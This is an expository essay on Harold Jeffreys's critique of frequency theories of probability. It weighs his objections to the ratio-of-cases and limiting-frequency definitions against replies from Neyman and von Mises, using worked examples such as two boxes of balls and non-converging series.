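# Jeffreys's critique of frequency theories of probability, and whether it has been answered

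## Jeffreys, his question and the two ways of understanding probability

A frequency theory of probability identifies a probability with a proportion, such as the share of throws in which a die shows six or the share of patients who recover from an operation. Harold Jeffreys (1891–1989), a British geophysicist, argued that no such theory can work. He held that the statisticians who defined probability by frequencies never used their own definitions, and that science needs probability to mean the degree of belief that is reasonable on stated evidence. His arguments are part of a long dispute about what probability statements mean and what can be inferred from data.

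Jeffreys worked at Cambridge, where he was a fellow of St John's College from 1914 until his death and became Plumian Professor of Astronomy. Geophysicists know him for discovering that the Earth's core is liquid. He first read about probability at fourteen or fifteen, in his father's copy of a book by Isaac Todhunter, and never saw any difficulty in it, as Etz and Wagenmakers report in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015). He began his own work on probability with Dorothy Wrinch (1894–1976), a mathematician then lecturing at University College London. They published papers in 1919, 1921 and 1923, which he later called "the basis of all my later work on scientific inference". He then published *Scientific Inference* in 1931 and *Theory of Probability* in 1939, with revised editions in 1948 and 1961. The 1919 paper opens with an attack on frequency definitions,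 and his fullest version of the attack is in Chapter VII of *Theory of Probability*. The statistician Dennis Lindley, who attended Jeffreys's lectures in 1946–47, recalled in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009) that he wrote the book mainly to give scientists like himself tools for their own observations.

### How observations can support a law

The problem behind all this work is learning from experience. A botanist who has seen many mustard plants is confident that the next mustard seed will produce yellow flowers with four petals. As Jeffreys (1948) points out in *Theory of Probability*, no number of past plants proves this, because an exception is always logically possible.

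His main example is a falling body. Suppose that a stone dropped from rest has fallen 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres after one, two and three seconds. The usual law, distance = 4.9t², fits these observations exactly. So does distance = 4.9t² + (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because the extra term is zero at each of the three times. At four seconds, however, the usual law gives 78.4 metres and the other gives 84.4. Multiplying the extra term by other numbers yields infinitely many more laws that fit the past observations exactly, though nearly all of them will fail at the next one. Deductive logic gives no reason to prefer any one of these laws over the others.

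Physicists choose the simplest law that fits their observations. Some writers called this choice a mere convenience that makes description more economical. Jeffreys answered that people choose the simplest law because they think it is the most likely to predict correctly. Convenience, he argued, would not explain why sailors trust their ships to the predictions of the *Nautical Almanac*, which depend on the law of gravitation. If he is right, scientists constantly judge which laws are more likely on evidence that proves none of them, and a theory of scientific inference has to explain what "likely" means in those judgments.

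The older theory of probability, which came from Laplace, did not explain it well. Laplace assumed that in a class of n things, every possible number with some property, from 0 to n, is equally probable beforehand. The philosopher C. D. Broad showed in 1918 that, on this assumption, if someone samples m of the things and all have the property, the probability that all n have it is (m + 1)/(n + 1). If someone checked a thousand apple trees out of a million and all of them bore apples, the general law that all million do would have a probability of about one in a thousand. Jeffreys called this result "preposterous", and it led him and Wrinch to work on the problem. According to Etz and Wagenmakers, Jeffreys and Wrinch solved it by giving the law itself a prior probability that does not shrink as the class grows.

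### Probability on given data

Jeffreys treats a probability as a relation between a proposition and a body of data. In a passage of *Scientific Inference*, which MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Probability* reprints, he imagines a man a quarter of a mile from a station who sees 12.55 on a church clock and hopes to catch the one o'clock train. If the man meets an astronomer who vouches for the clock, he grows more confident. If a crowded omnibus passes him, he expects a queue at the ticket office. The probability that he catches the train changes with his information, even though nothing about the train has changed. Jeffreys adds that a proposition has exactly one probability on any one set of data, so a person who assigns a different one is wrong, as a person can be wrong about a proof.

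He writes P(p | q) for the number that expresses the probability of a proposition p on data q, and one reads it "the probability of p given q". These numbers obey an addition rule and a product rule. If p and r cannot both be true on data q, then

P(p or r | q) = P(p | q) + P(r | q).

For any two propositions,

P(p and r | q) = P(p | q) × P(r | p and q).

The last factor includes p among the data, and Jeffreys uses an example to show the error that results from leaving it out. Suppose everybody in a population has two eyes of the same colour, and half the people have blue eyes and half have brown. The probability of a blue left eye is ½, and so is the probability of a brown right eye. Multiplying them gives a probability of ¼ that a person has a blue left eye and a brown right eye, although the data exclude such people. The correct second factor is the probability of a brown right eye given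 a blue left one, which is 0.

Bayes's rule follows from the product rule. Let h be a hypothesis, d some new observations and b whatever one knew before. The product rule gives the probability of h and d together in two forms, as P(d | b) × P(h | d and b) and as P(h | b) × P(d | h and b). Equating them and dividing by P(d | b) gives

P(h | d and b) = P(h | b) × P(d | h and b) / P(d | b).

Here P(h | b) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, P(d | h and b) is the likelihood, and the left side is the posterior probability. Jeffreys took the term "likelihood" from the statistician R. A. Fisher. The divisor is the same for every hypothesis under comparison, so each posterior probability is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Jeffreys called this the principle of inverse probability and regarded it as the chief rule in learning from experience.

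Suppose a gardener has an unlabelled packet of seeds and considers two hypotheses: every seed will give yellow flowers, or each seed will do so with probability ½. She has no reason to favour either. She plants three seeds, and all three give yellow flowers.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every seed yellow | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Each seed yellow with probability ½ | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/9 |

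The products add up to 9/16, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The prior matters most when data are few. A gardener who started with a prior of only 1/10 for "every seed yellow" would reach 8/17, just under a half, after three yellow flowers, but over 99 per cent after ten. The calculation is easier in odds. Three yellow flowers multiply the odds on the first hypothesis by 8, whatever they were before, and ten multiply them by 1,024. This form of the rule was new when Wrinch and Jeffreys published it in 1921.

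### A definition of probability and a way of doing statistics

The dispute is over whether it makes sense to put numbers in the table's column of priors; nobody disputes the arithmetic. If a probability is a proportion, "every seed in this packet is yellow" has a probability only if the packet comes from a population of packets, a certain share of which contain only yellow seeds. There is no such population for Newton's law of gravitation, so on this view the law has no probability.

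People use the word "frequentist" both for a definition of probability and for a family of statistical methods. A frequency definition is an account of what it means to say that the probability of a six is 1/6. Statisticians judge frequentist methods by how often the methods would err in repeated use. A common example is the rule of rejecting a hypothesis whenever the data fall in a region that has a probability of only 5 per cent if the hypothesis is true. The justification for this rule is that people who always follow it will reject only 5 per cent of the true hypotheses they test.

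A person can define probability by frequencies and still use Bayesian methods. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published an example in 1932 that Etz and Wagenmakers work through. The plant *Primula sinensis* has twelve pairs of chromosomes, so two genes picked at random lie on different chromosomes in 11/12 of cases. If they do, half the offspring should show a new combination of the two traits; if they share a chromosome, the proportion can be anything from nought to a half. Haldane supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings showed new combinations. Bayes's rule then lowers the probability that the genes lie on different chromosomes from 11/12 to 0.028. His prior is a proportion of gene pairs, so a person who defines probability by frequencies can follow every step. Conversely, a statistician can use 5 per cent tests and treat probability as a mathematical quantity with no definition beyond its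 rules.

Jeffreys attacked both frequency definitions of probability and the direct methods of statistics, and the title of his Chapter VII, "Frequency Definitions and Direct Methods", names them separately. He argued that the definitions give either values that their own users reject or no values at all. He objected that a statistician who uses the methods calculates how probable the data are on a hypothesis, whereas a scientist with one set of data wants to know which hypothesis to believe, and that getting from one to the other requires a further principle, which the statistician has not stated. The two arguments need separate answers, because a satisfactory frequency definition would not show that 5 per cent tests are a sensible guide to belief, and good results from such tests would not answer his objections to the definitions.

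Jeffreys seldom disputed other statisticians' results. He wrote that "their practice is far better than their precept", and he opened Chapter VII with Lord Mansfield's advice to a new colonial governor to decide his cases but never give reasons, since the judgments would probably be right and the reasons certainly wrong. In the preface he thanked Fisher for answering the questions of "a not very docile pupil". Jeffreys concluded from the agreement between their results and his that statisticians must be using the notion of reasonable belief without noticing. That does not quite follow, because two methods can agree on ordinary problems for many reasons. A frequentist could equally say that Jeffreys's prior probabilities do little harm when data are plentiful. The agreement was also incomplete. In his tests of 1935, unlike the usual ones, the number of standard errors needed for a significant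 difference grows with the size of the sample.

### The definitions and the rules for judging them

Jeffreys distinguishes three definitions of probability. The oldest, which he finds in De Moivre and in the work of the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is the number of cases in which a proposition is true divided by the number of possible cases. The second, that of John Venn and Richard von Mises, is the limit that the proportion of successes approaches as the number of trials tends to infinity. The third, which he associates with Fisher and before him with the physicist Willard Gibbs, is the proportion of successes in an infinite population of possible trials, imagined as already complete.

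Measure theory has not settled this debate. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau 2008), a guide to the book for present-day statisticians, calls the debate no longer relevant because mathematicians now derive probability from measure theory. But measure theory fixes only the rules that probabilities obey, and Jeffreys and his opponents mostly agreed on those. It doesn't determine what a probability of 0.9 means when somebody attaches it to a law or to the next throw of a coin.

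Jeffreys judged the definitions by eight rules for any theory of inference, which he set out in section 1.1 of the book. He offered the rules as plausible and asked readers to see where they lead, without claiming to prove them, just as mathematicians do not prove their axioms. His critique depends mainly on three of them.

Rule 3 is that a theory must be applicable in practice. A definition is useless unless people can recognise the thing defined when they meet it, and no estimate may depend on an impossible experiment. Since nobody can make infinitely many observations, Jeffreys rejected definitions of probability that use a limit or an infinite population. He needed other arguments against the ratio of cases, which involves no infinity when the cases are finite in number. Robert and colleagues doubt that the rule matters much in practice, though they see that the exclusion of frequency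 arguments depends on it. A frequentist can also object that physicists speak of the velocity of a body at an instant, which is a limit that nobody measures, and that by Jeffreys's own rule 8 an objection counts for nothing if a similar one would invalidate part of accepted pure mathematics. Jeffreys therefore has to show that the limit of a series of random trials is more problematic than other limits. He argues that a mathematician finds a limit from a law connecting successive terms, and a random series has no such law.

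Rule 5 forbids a theory to deny any empirical proposition in advance. Jeffreys argues that frequency definitions break this rule, because a person who postulates that the proportion of heads will settle to a limit has asserted something about possible experiments before making any. He goes further and concludes that no definition of probability in terms of observations or the structure of the world is admissible. The rule also counts against his predecessors. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* describes Laplace's even spread of probability as a denial, without evidence, that a general law is ever true. Broad had exposed this fault, and Wrinch and Jeffreys repaired it.

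Rule 6 is that postulates should be as few as possible, which makes frequency definitions attractive. Wrinch and Jeffreys granted in *On Some Aspects of the Theory of Probability* (1919) that if probability were a frequency, its laws would be theorems of pure mathematics and would need no postulates of their own. Jeffreys's theory starts from an undefined notion and from an axiom that, on given data, one proposition is always more probable than another, less probable or equally so. He thought the wish to avoid that axiom "very laudable", but denied that defining probability by a limit or an infinite population reduced the number of assumptions, because users of these definitions must still assume that the proportion exists and, in general, that the product rule holds for it. Jeffreys regarded equal priors as the formal way of saying that one has no ground for choosing between hypotheses,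 not as a further assumption. A critic who does count them as an assumption will find that his theory assumes more than the frequency theories do.

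## Probability as a ratio of possible cases

The oldest definition of probability comes from games of chance, in which a player can list every possible outcome. Abraham de Moivre's *The Doctrine of Chances*, first published in English in 1718, measures the probability of an event as the number of chances by which it may happen divided by the number by which it may either happen or fail. An event with three chances to happen and two to fail has a probability of 3/5. Jeffreys writes the ratio as m/n, where n is the number of possible alternatives and m is the number in which a proposition p is true. The modern work he cites for this definition is Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937).

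On this definition the product rule is simple arithmetic. If p is true in m of the n cases, and q is also true in l of those m, then l/n = m/n × l/m.

### Which cases to count

Defining probability as a ratio of possible cases can give different answers, because people can list the same possibilities in different ways. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis*, asked for the probability that at least one of two dice shows a six. The dice can fall in 6 × 6 = 36 ways, of which 11 include a six, so the probability is 11/36. But someone who ignores which die is which will count only 21 combinations, of which 6 include a six, and will get 6/21. The accepted answer is 11/36, but the definition gives no reason to prefer it. Poincaré concluded that one has to add "provided the cases are equally probable", and so define the probable by the probable.

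Laplace defined probability as the ratio of favourable cases to possible cases, provided the cases are "equally possible". Wrinch and Jeffreys objected in 1919 that possibility has no degrees, because on given data a proposition is either possible or not. Laplace allowed that an unsymmetrical coin may be more likely to fall heads than tails, though both are possible, so by "equally possible" he must have meant "equally probable". Wrinch and Jeffreys denied that the rule defines probability, but they kept it as a principle of inference. The principle is that if exactly one of n propositions is true, and all are equally probable on the data, the probability that the true one is among a given m of them is m/n. They also doubted that anyone could repair the definition by picking out the unit cases in some other way, since a method that worked for every subject would have to be about as general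 as the notion of truth.

De Moivre's definition does not contain the word "equally", although he relied on the idea to justify his rules, as when he imagined an event that may "equally happen" to any of five people. Leaving the word out avoids the circularity but gives no ground for preferring one list of cases to another. Jeffreys illustrates this with a hand at bridge. The ace of spades may go to any of four players, so the probability that I get it is 1/4. Counting whole deals gives the same value, because exactly a quarter of the 52!/(13!)⁴ possible deals give me the ace.

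With several deals, the definition can give more than one answer. Suppose we play four hands and I want the probability of getting the ace every time. If the cases are sequences of four deals, I get the ace every time in one of 256, so the probability is 1/256. But I could also say that the number of times I get it must be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes five cases and a probability of 1/5. Both counts satisfy the definition as Jeffreys states it. Card players use the first because they think all deals, but not all five totals, are equally likely.

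Jeffreys adds that even the accepted ratio is useless on this definition. If 1/256 means only that one sequence in 256 has a certain property, it gives a player no reason to be surprised at getting the ace four times running. Some writers tried to supply a reason by pointing out that a player who received every possible deal once would hold the ace in exactly a quarter of them. Jeffreys replied that deals can repeat before every possible deal has occurred, just as a collector of cigarette cards can get a dozen copies of one card before getting some of the others.

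### Two boxes and a biased die

His best-known example does not depend on a long series. One box holds a white ball and a black ball, and another holds one white and two black. Somebody picks a box at random and then a ball at random from that box. There are five balls, of which two are white, so according to Jeffreys the definition gives a probability of 2/5 for white. The accepted answer uses the product rule for each white ball and adds the results:

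1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

In the first edition of his book, Jeffreys wrote that the definition's value "is one that its user immediately rejects". He added "often" in the second edition.

In *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability*, Neyman (1952) answered that 2/5 comes from Jeffreys's rewording of Neyman's definition, not from the definition itself. Neyman always speaks of the probability that an object A has a property B, and he requires the user to specify the set of all the objects A, which he calls the fundamental probability set. In the question about the boxes, each object is a pair of selections, a box and then a ball. "At random" means that half the pairs begin with each box, that half of those beginning with the first box end with a white ball, and that a third of those beginning with the second box end with a white ball. Neyman leaves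 the size of the set open, but twelve pairs are enough to show the result.

| Box selected | Ball selected | Pairs out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First | White | 3 |
| First | Black | 3 |
| Second | White | 2 |
| Second | Black | 4 |

Five pairs out of twelve end with a white ball. The ratio 2/5 is only the proportion of the balls that are white. De Moivre would not have given 2/5 as the probability, because his rule for dependent events also gives 5/12.

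Jeffreys had written that "white" cannot be expressed as five alternatives out of twelve, and he thanked Janina Hosiasson for the point. She was a Polish philosopher of probability who had been Neyman's assistant in Warsaw. Neyman thought it most unlikely that she could have failed at so simple a problem, and suspected her of "a somewhat mischievous joke". A reader's comment on the Error Statistics blog post *Was Janina Hosiasson pulling Harold Jeffreys' leg?* (2013) grants that Neyman's repair works but asks whether the remark credited to her is true. For a single draw it seems to be. There are five balls, so there are five distinguishable results, and nothing in the boxes divides them into twelve. Neyman gets the right answer by counting twelve pairs, but these are imagined repetitions of the draw, and he has to build the proportions 1/2 and 1/3 into the set before he counts.

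A biased die raises the same issue. Any of its six faces may come up, so under the definition m/n each has a probability of 1/6, however the die is loaded, and calling it biased has no meaning. Yet statisticians throw the die and give up the value 1/6 if sixes come up much too often. Jeffreys calls this a contradiction and says that they have "set up and forgotten" the definition "before the ink is dry". The definition assumes only that six results are possible, and the throws confirm that they are, so its users have no ground for changing the value.

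Neyman separates the sides of a die from its throws. One side in six has six points on it, and no experiment can alter that. The probability of throwing a six refers to a set of throws. If the set is a hundred past throws, one finds the probability by counting the sixes. If it is a hundred future throws, the probability is unknown until somebody makes them. Most often the set is hypothetical, and the statistician assumes a proportion of sixes and works out what follows. A die is then biased if the proportion is not 1/6, and one can change one's mind about whether it is biased without contradiction.

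De Moivre had dealt with unequal players in a similar way. He represented a difference in skill by giving the better player more chances to win a single game, and he thought that one could estimate this number from observation. One could likewise give a loaded die ten chances of a six and eight of each other face, fifty in all, which makes the probability of a six 1/5. But nobody can find these fifty chances by examining the die. One picks the numbers to fit a probability already estimated from throws, so the counting no longer explains where the probability comes from.

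In genetics, a theory does supply the list of cases. The son of two dark-eyed parents may have dark or blue eyes, and counting these as the two possible cases gives dark eyes a probability of 1/2. On the simple theory of inheritance that Jeffreys uses, if each parent also had one blue-eyed parent, three of the four combinations of inherited factors produce dark eyes, so the probability is 3/4. Jeffreys asks why a definition of probability should depend on a hypothesis about heredity, and says that if it may, the choice of alternatives becomes arbitrary. This objection is too strong, because breeding experiments favour the hypothesis, and a geneticist's choice of cases is no more arbitrary than the rest of genetics. But the example does show that the list of cases came from knowledge about the world and not from the definition.

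### Continuous quantities

When a quantity can take any value in a range, there are infinitely many cases, and a ratio of two infinite numbers has no definite value. Mathematicians replace the number of cases in a set by its measure, a generalisation of length and area. Jeffreys objects that a continuous set has many possible measures. Suppose a square tile has a side between 0 and 10 centimetres. Sides shorter than 5 centimetres take up half the range of lengths, but the same tiles have areas below 25 square centimetres, which is a quarter of the range from 0 to 100. The ratios differ even though length and area each determine the other. In general, any function that always rises as the quantity rises can label the same cases, and it will usually measure them differently.

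Jeffreys says that pure mathematicians can prove theorems that hold for every measure, but statisticians have to choose one, and he complains that they do not explain their choice. The obvious measure of a range of values is its length, but for a quantity with no upper or lower bound this would give every finite range a probability of zero. Statisticians who deal with errors of observation use the area under the bell-shaped normal curve, although the definition does not require it.

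Neyman had already made the main point in the 1937 paper, with an old puzzle about the chords of a circle. The problem is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random is longer than a given length, say the radius. One way to draw the chord is to choose a direction from the centre, all directions counting equally, and then a distance from the centre, all distances up to the radius counting equally. Chords longer than the radius are those closer to the centre than 0.866 of the radius, so the probability is 0.866. Another way is to choose the two ends, all points on the circumference counting equally. The chord is longer than the radius if the ends are more than 60 degrees apart, which is true for 240 of the 360 degrees where the second end can fall, so the probability is 2/3. The question is not definite until someone specifies the measure, and Neyman regarded both answers as correct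 because they belong to different problems.

### Neyman's measure as part of a model

In the 1937 paper, probability is the measure of the objects with property B divided by the measure of all the objects A. The measure may be any function of sets that is never negative, is zero for an empty set and positive for the whole, and is additive for sets that do not overlap. The number of members meets these conditions when the set is finite, so m/n is a special case. They do not fix the measure's values, and neither do Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933, to which Neyman refers his readers.

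Neyman insists that "equally probable" has no part in this definition. When he writes that all directions are equally probable, he means only that he has defined the measure of a set of chords in a certain way. This avoids the circularity of which Wrinch and Jeffreys accused Laplace, but the definition no longer determines the value of any probability. A statistician has to assume a measure, as a physicist assumes a law of force, and then check whether the assumption fits.

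Neyman compared probability theory with geometry. If a large triangle is divided into four small ones, their areas add up exactly to its area, but areas calculated from measurements of a drawing will probably not quite agree. Geometry is useful because the agreement is good enough. Likewise, Neyman calls a probability set an adequate representation of a real experiment if, in long series, the proportions of the various results come close enough "in our opinion" to the probabilities calculated from the set. The value 1/2 will represent a coin only if the coin is well balanced and suitably tossed.

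Jeffreys was therefore unfair to Neyman on the two boxes and the die. He must have known the paper, since he had communicated it to the Royal Society. His version, m/n, omits both the specified set of objects and the measure, and so gives results that Neyman's definition does not. In the 1948 edition he discusses measures, naming Neyman and the Swedish statistician Harald Cramér, but he treats the need to choose one as an embarrassment to them, although Neyman had stated it openly.

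The jibe about the drying ink also does not apply to the 1937 paper, which makes substantial use of the definition. Neyman considers the average income of people living in London in 1935. This is a single fixed number, so the set has one member, and the probability that the number lies between £100 and £300 is either 0 or 1, even if nobody knows which. He remarks that on Jeffreys's theory economic knowledge could give this probability any value in between. He did not call Jeffreys mistaken. He thought contradictory theories of probability could all be legitimate if each was consistent, like Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, and that the choice between them was a matter of taste and convenience.

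Neyman's later reply adds a logical objection. Jeffreys claimed that no consistent theory of probability can do without reasonable belief. Neyman argues that to prove this, Jeffreys would have had to derive that notion from the theorems of the rival theory, whereas he only gave examples in which a rival definition seems to go wrong. Neyman is right, because even if every example had succeeded, a better definition without reasonable belief might still have been possible.

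Jeffreys was right that a list of possibilities is not enough to fix a probability. Poincaré's dice, the four hands of bridge and the tile all show this, and Neyman agreed. A critic can also use the tile against Jeffreys wherever he spreads prior probability evenly over the values of an unknown quantity. Jeffreys's complaint about the use of the ratio still has some force. A card player wants to know what to expect from the next deal, and a measure on a set of imagined deals does not help her unless she has some reason to be guided by it. Neyman writes of an ordinary coin that "it is very probable that the frequency of heads will not approach" 1/2. He could say that he means a proportion of coins, but he names no set of coins, and the sentence reads more naturally as a statement of what it is reasonable to believe. His stated answer to the card player is that long runs of real deals agree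 with the model. His theory therefore needs long-run frequencies to connect it with cards and dice, but not to define probability.

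## Probability as the limit of a frequency

The Cambridge logician John Venn and the mathematician Richard von Mises defined probability as a long-run frequency. Suppose somebody throws a die forever, and it has shown m sixes after n throws. The proportion m/n jumps about at first and then changes more and more slowly. If it approaches a fixed number p as n grows, then p is the probability of a six.

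The proportion m/n approaches p, or has the limit p, if for every margin ε greater than zero there is a number of trials n₀ after which m/n always stays within ε of p. If p is 1/2 and ε is 0.01, for example, m/n must eventually stay between 0.49 and 0.51. The same must be true of every narrower range around 1/2, though it may take more trials.

Venn published his version in 1866. He thought probability belonged to a long series whose single cases are irregular but whose proportions become steady. But he doubted that proportions in nature stay steady forever. Death rates look regular over a few thousand cases but drift over a long enough period as conditions change, whereas pennies seem to give heads about as often now as they ever did. Venn wrote that to speak of the limit of a death rate, we have to replace the actual series with an imaginary one in which conditions do not change. He admitted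 that this might not quite agree with the facts and adopted it for precision.

Von Mises developed his theory from 1919 and explained it to general readers in a German book of 1928. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941) he compared "probability" with "energy", which physicists define exactly without trying to cover everyday usage. He applied "probability" only to mass phenomena, such as games of chance or deaths in a large population, and refused to ask how probable it is that Napoleon was a real person. He held that a probability belongs to a whole series, never to a single throw. He called a suitable series a collective, and required that its relative frequencies have limits and that the series be irregular. The philosopher C. D. Broad, reviewing the second edition of the 1928 book in *Critical Notices* (1937), reports that von Mises regarded a die's probability of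 showing six as a physical property of the die, like its weight, and took the experience of gamblers, casinos and lotteries as evidence that the limits exist.

Jeffreys preferred this definition to the ratio of cases in one respect, because it does not fix the value of a probability in advance. A statistician can therefore call a die biased and change the estimate without contradiction. But Jeffreys objected that the definition supplies no values at all.

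### Jeffreys's argument

The argument in Chapter VII has five steps.

1. Nobody has ever observed an infinite series of trials, and nobody ever will.
2. Any finite run of results is consistent with every possible limit, and with there being no limit.
3. Observation alone therefore cannot establish that a limit exists, or what it is.
4. The conditions of a random experiment cannot establish it either, because a series without a limit is one of the possible results.
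5. Anyone who uses the definition must therefore assume that the limit exists, and must get its value from some further hypothesis.

If the argument is sound, the definition breaks Jeffreys's rules for theories of inference, because nobody can apply it, it does not reduce the number of assumptions needed, and it requires assumptions in advance about the results of experiments.

The claim about finite runs follows from arithmetic. Suppose that a coin lands heads on each of its first 1,000 tosses, and that heads and tails alternate from then on. After a million tosses there have been 500,500 heads, a proportion of 0.5005, and the limit is exactly 1/2. If instead the first 1,000 tosses divide equally between heads and tails and all the rest are heads, the limit is 1. The limit does not depend on the results of any finite run of initial tosses.

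A finite run may still be evidence about the limit. Most people who saw 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would think a limit near 1/2 much more credible than one near 0.9. Jeffreys agreed, but his reason was that such a result would be very improbable if the chance of heads were 0.9. That reason depends on the probability of a particular finite run, and a limit of 0.9 does not by itself imply anything about that probability.

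Robert Leslie Ellis, a Cambridge mathematician, wrote in 1849 that he could not separate the judgement that one event is more likely than another from the belief that it will occur more often in the long run. Jeffreys answered with a coin that we know to be biased without knowing which way. Given what we know before the first toss, neither side is more likely, so on Ellis's principle heads and tails should occur equally often in the long run. But one side will come up more often, whichever way the bias goes. Von Mises could accept the example, since he gave "probability" no meaning for a single toss and would say that the coin's probability of heads is unknown. Still, the example shows that people use "likely" in a sense that the limit definition leaves out.

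### A series that never settles

Wrinch and Jeffreys supported the claim that a limit may not exist with an example. Write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let the results be

1 0 11 0000 11111111 ...

Each block after the opening 1 is as long as everything before it, so the proportion of 1s at the end of each block is easy to calculate.

| Terms so far | 1s so far | Proportion of 1s |
|---|---|---|
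| 4 | 3 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 16 | 11 | 0.688 |
| 32 | 11 | 0.344 |
| 64 | 43 | 0.672 |
| 128 | 43 | 0.336 |

A block of 0s doubles the number of terms without adding a success, so it halves the proportion. A block of 1s brings the proportion halfway to 1. If the proportion is 2/3, the next block of 0s takes it to 1/3 and the next block of 1s takes it back to 2/3. The series approaches this cycle, so the proportion swings for ever between values near 1/3 and 2/3. Each swing takes twice as long as the one before, and an observer who stopped at a convenient moment could easily think the proportion had settled.

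The 1919 example was about selection. If a class contains infinitely many successes and infinitely many failures, its members can be picked out in an order that makes the frequency of success tend to any limit between 0 and 1, or to none. The limit therefore depends on the order, and Venn needed a rule to exclude unsuitable orders. In his book Jeffreys used a similar series to make a point about randomness. He held that earlier results in a random experiment make no difference to the next one, so no possible result can be ruled out at any stage. A fair coin could therefore produce a series with no limit, just as it could produce heads for ever. Von Mises did not count such a series as random, because his definition of a collective requires limits to exist. Jeffreys objected to that assumption.

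### The product rule

A theory of probability also needs the product rule, and Venn obtained it by considering one series inside another. Suppose that in n trials an event A happens m times, and that another event B happens in l of those m trials. Then

l/n = m/n × l/m.

If m/n and l/m both have limits as n grows without bound, then l/n also has a limit, equal to the product of those limits. The probability of A and B together is therefore the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

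Jeffreys accepted the algebra but pointed out that it does not show that l/m has a limit, or that B would occur with the same limiting frequency among cases of A collected in some other way. We have to assume both each time.

The assumption fails in a case built from the Wrinch–Jeffreys blocks. Let A happen on every odd-numbered trial, so that its limiting frequency is 1/2. Let B happen exactly when A does in the blocks of 1s, and exactly when A does not in the blocks of 0s. B happens in exactly half the trials of any block of two or more, so its limiting frequency is also 1/2. But A and B happen together in half the trials of a 1-block and in none of the trials of a 0-block. Their joint frequency is therefore about half the proportion of 1s in the original series, and it swings between about 1/6 and about 1/3. It is 22/64, or 0.34, after 64 trials and 22/128, or 0.17, after 128. A and B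 each have a probability by the limit definition, but "A and B" has none, and neither does "B given A".

The result is the same if tosses of a fair coin replace the regular alternation of A. One person records each toss as it falls, and another records it unchanged during the 1-blocks and reversed during the 0-blocks. The two records look equally irregular, and each has heads half the time, but the frequency with which both have heads never settles. Broad was therefore wrong to say that a combination of two collectives will certainly have limiting frequencies. Von Mises needed a further condition, that collectives be combinable, and held that only observation could show whether two collectives are independent.

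Jeffreys's own theory is not much more economical in its assumptions. Wrinch and Jeffreys proved the product rule only for propositions that can be divided into equally probable alternatives, and assumed it for the rest. They also assumed that every proposition has a probability on any data, which is a larger assumption than the existence of a limit in any one series. In his book Jeffreys claimed only that the limit definition saves no assumptions, and the example of A and B supports this.

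Jeffreys also wrote that frequency definitions appear at the beginning of a work and "are never heard of again". That is unfair to von Mises, who used his definition to solve problems. One of them concerns a match won by the first player to win two games out of three. A player who wins 0.6 of single games would win 0.648 of such matches if the players always played all three games. In practice they stop when one of them has won two, which divides the same sequence of games into groups of two or three instead of groups of three. Von Mises asked why the limiting frequency of won matches should be the same in both cases, and derived the answer from the irregularity of the sequence of games. The ordinary rules also give 0.648 for the shortened match, although von Mises believed that no rival theory could even state the problem. The probability of winning the first two games is 0.36, and the probability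 of winning one of the first two and then the third is 0.288.

### What the law of large numbers proves

Many people believe that James Bernoulli's theorem of 1713 guarantees the limit. Suppose that the probability of success is r at every trial, whatever the results of the earlier ones. Bernoulli proved that, for any margin ε, the probability that the proportion of successes m/n lies within ε of r approaches 1 as n increases. With a fair coin, the probability that heads make up between 49 and 51 per cent of the tosses is about 0.24 for 100 tosses and more than 0.95 for 10,000.

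The word "probability" occurs in both the premise and the conclusion of the theorem, and it must mean the same in both. Broad, following von Mises, worked out what the theorem means if every probability is a limit. Suppose heads has the limiting frequency r in an endless series of throws. If we divide the series into sets of 10,000 throws, the proportion of sets in which the frequency of heads is close to r also has a limit, which is nearly 1. On this reading, the theorem neither repeats the definition nor contradicts it, and von Mises was right to reject both charges. But the theorem derives the second limit from the first, so it cannot show that the first exists.

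Bernoulli's theorem also concerns one value of n at a time, whereas a limit requires the proportion to stay close to r for ever. For a fixed margin ε, Wrinch and Jeffreys added up the probabilities that m/n would be outside the margin after n₀ + 1 trials, after n₀ + 2, and so on without end. The sum is finite, and a large enough n₀ makes it as small as we like. So if n₀ is large, it is highly probable that the proportion will stay within this margin in all later trials. Wrinch and Jeffreys denied that this makes a limit even highly probable, because a limit requires the same thing for every margin at once.

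Whether they were right depends on how probabilities add up. Their axioms let us add the probabilities of two propositions that cannot both be true, and hence of any finite number of such propositions. Kolmogorov's axioms extend the rule to an infinite list of such propositions, a property called countable additivity. It follows that the probability that at least one proposition on any infinite list is true cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities.

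With that rule, the result for single margins is enough. Take the margins 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on. For the margin 1/10, choose a starting point late enough that the probability of the proportion falling outside the margin at any later point is at most 1/200. For 1/100, choose one that makes this probability at most 1/400, and keep halving the bound for each further margin. These probabilities add up to no more than 1/100. So there is a probability of at least 99/100 that the proportion stays within every margin from that margin's starting point onwards, and a series that does this has the limit r. Because the same reasoning works with any smaller total in place of 1/100, the probability that the limit is r is 1.

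One possible reason for Wrinch and Jeffreys to refuse this step is that, without countable additivity, propositions of negligible probability can add up to a certainty. They discuss such a case themselves, in which all whole numbers are equally probable. Each number then has a probability smaller than any finite number, though one of them must be the right one. But they had already added infinitely many probabilities to get their result for a single margin, and their axioms do not justify that sum either. They should have either accepted that the limit has probability 1 or given up the result they started from. They also said that Venn needed one n₀ that works with certainty for every series, but a limit requires only that each series have its own.

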